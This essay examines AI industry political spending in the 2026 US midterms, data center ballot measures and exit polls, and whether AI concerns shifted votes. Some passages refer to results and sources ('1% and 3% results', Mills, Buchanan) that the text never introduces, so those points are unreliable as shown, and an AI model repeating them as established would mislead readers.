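AI companies, their executives and their investors had given over $180 million to super PACs and other political groups before the midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Super PACs can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The donors didn't all want the same thing, since they included both Anthropic, which wants binding safety rules, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman.

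The two main networks were Leading the Future, with money from Brockman and Silicon Valley investors, and Public First, which supports AI regulation. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, tracked their spending for The Intercept. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) relays the main figures from his analysis of Federal Election Commission records:

- The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries.
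- They spent $21.3 million of that for or against one candidate, Alex Bores.
- Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October and still had $34 million in cash.
- Only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

Bores, a New York state legislator who wrote an AI regulation bill, lost the Democratic primary for the state's 12th congressional district to Micah Lasher in June. The industry could call that a success, but money came in on both sides, and Democrats in the district may simply have preferred Lasher. Bores thought the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

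Ad spending about data centers in the general election was much larger, and most of it opposed the industry. Newsweek reported that Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on ads attacking data centers. That is nearly three times what the two AI networks spent in the primaries.

The side backed by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs lost nine of the twelve competitive races that had a result by the morning after the election, according to White (2026) in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. The super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side in these races and $28.3 million on the winning side. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, adds that the same committees won every race that had been safe from the start. These totals combine two industries, and because AI super PACs put little directly into contested races, much of the losing money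 probably came from the cryptocurrency industry. Committees that backed Republicans in competitive seats would also have lost most of those races in a year like 2026, whatever voters thought of AI.

### Three races and 41 local measures

By 6 November, Democrats had won 54 seats in the Senate and 259 in the House. *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (Aronoff, 2026) calls this their biggest congressional landslide in half a century. Data centers were a prominent issue in several of the races they won.

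In South Carolina, Republican Senator Darline Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat whose ads called her "Data Center Darline". Graham had benefited from $4.5 million of AI money, and her campaign was AI super PACs' biggest general election bet, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The ads accused Graham of caring more about the president's data center plans than about the cost of living, so a voter could agree with them without having an opinion on AI.

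The argument in Ohio was also about money. Sherrod Brown, the Democrat who defeated Senator Jon Husted, ran an ad blaming him for giving away $2.5 billion to the companies and billionaires behind a huge data center in Wood County. Husted had sponsored a bill to stop households and small businesses from paying for the grid upgrades that data centers need. The bill failed, but he could still present himself as on the side of people with high bills.

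In Texas, Gina Hinojosa urged Governor Greg Abbott to halt data center construction until the legislature could pass restrictions, according to Ruddock's *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026). She went on to beat Abbott, who, Mills reports, had also become more skeptical of data centers as the election approached. Democrats who took a hard line on data centers also won the governorships of Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

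Candidates in these campaigns evidently thought data centers were worth talking about, at least for a while, but some evidence suggests that doing so didn't win votes. Reason cites an analysis posted on X which found that Democrats who led their advertising with data centers tended to do worse than those who didn't. Before the election, operatives from both parties had told the New York Post that the message was performing poorly. Reason's explanation is that Republicans had turned against data centers too, so Democrats couldn't stand out by opposing them. Democrats in harder races may also have been more willing to try the message, in which case they would have done worse anyway.

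The clearest votes on the subject were local. Voters in 41 places decided measures on data centers, and opponents of development won 40. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers build. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to require reviews of data centers and other projects.

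The ballot measure results are strong evidence of opinion, though organizers presumably chose places where people were already angry. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said he saw little difference between how Democratic and Republican areas voted on the measures. The results are much weaker evidence of how much the issue mattered to voters, because a Republican could vote against a data center and for every Republican on the same ballot. The results might have been quite different if Republicans had needed to vote against their party to stop a data center.

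The measures are also poor evidence about AI risk. In an August University of Massachusetts survey, 65% of adults opposed data centers in their communities. When asked for reasons in their own words, 28% cited environmental concerns and 15% cited effects on their quality of life, such as noise, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026).

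Persily thinks broader anxiety about AI did affect how people saw data centers, and Buchanan's focus groups offer some support for this. Participants called the buildings "soulless" places where "nobody actually works". Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, said voters felt that the world was slipping out of their control, rather than anger about one specific thing AI was doing. That feeling may be related to the fear of losing control of AI, but it is much vaguer.

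### Did anyone vote differently because of AI?

Exit polls at first seem to contradict the 1% and 3% results. Data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Reason cites a similar majority from NBC's exit polls. (The two networks have shared exit poll interviews in past elections, so these may be the same answers.)

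Both kinds of result can be right, because voters can call any number of issues a major factor but name only one as the most important. The exit poll results suggest that many people were thinking about data centers, though the NBC poll suggests that few put them first. Neither result shows how many would have voted for somebody else if data centers had never come up.

CBS News also found that most voters who opposed data centers backed Democrats. This would be true even if the issue had changed no votes, because Democrats were more likely to oppose data centers to begin with. In the Massachusetts survey, 76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans were opposed. If there were equal numbers of each and everyone voted for their own party, Democrats would get 59% of opponents' votes (76 of every 128). CBS News found that most Republicans also opposed a local data center but still mostly voted Republican,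 so other things evidently mattered more to them.

The same problem affects Newsweek's finding that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the day after the election were AI boosters. It sounds damning, but the average Republican already leaned toward the boosters on data centers. Without the share of boosters among the Republicans who kept their seats, the figure doesn't show that boosters were more likely to lose. (The same article gives two out of five defeated Republican senators as 60%, when it is 40%.)

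Another exit poll, by Hart Research, gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centers among voters in battleground areas, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). Climate Power, which publicized the poll, has an interest in the result. Even if the figure is accurate, it doesn't show that people voted for Democrats because of data centers.

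Other explanations for the Democratic victory have much more support. Most voters seemed exhausted and exasperated by Trump, according to PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026). Americans trusted the two parties equally on the economy in July, but by October they favored Democrats by 37% to 28%, according to Ipsos' *9 questions companies should be asking after the midterms* (2026). Even Garofalo (2026), in *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results*, accepts that high prices, the war in Iran and the usual midterm losses for the president's party all pointed to a Democratic win. He thinks few people predicted its scale, so data centers could have added to it. But the Democrats' late gain on the economy could also explain why the win was bigger than expected.

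Republicans may well have lost some votes over AI data centers and electricity bills. There is hardly any evidence that fear of losing control of AI had the same effect, because the exit poll results and the ads were about data centers. Voters apparently still wanted whoever won to regulate AI, even though they hadn't voted on that basis. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies.

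We found no survey that isolates the effect of AI on the vote. A pollster could partly isolate it by interviewing the same people before and after the campaign and asking separately about loss of control, jobs and data centers. If 5% of the voters who worried about loss of control switched parties and only 3% of the rest did, a survey of 4,000 could detect the difference, which would have a margin of error of about 1.2 points. But the worried voters might have switched for another reason, such as also being more anxious about prices.

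An experiment with made-up candidates would deal with that problem. The pollster would show each voter several pairs of candidates, randomly assigning each candidate's party and positions on AI testing, prices and health care. Because nothing else would differ on average, any extra support for candidates who favored AI testing would be due to that position. With 2,000 voters judging five pairs each, the margin of error on the effect would be about 1.4 points. But everyone in the experiment reads the candidates' positions on AI, while many real voters never hear them, so the pollster would also have to ask voters in actual races whether they knew where their candidates stood.
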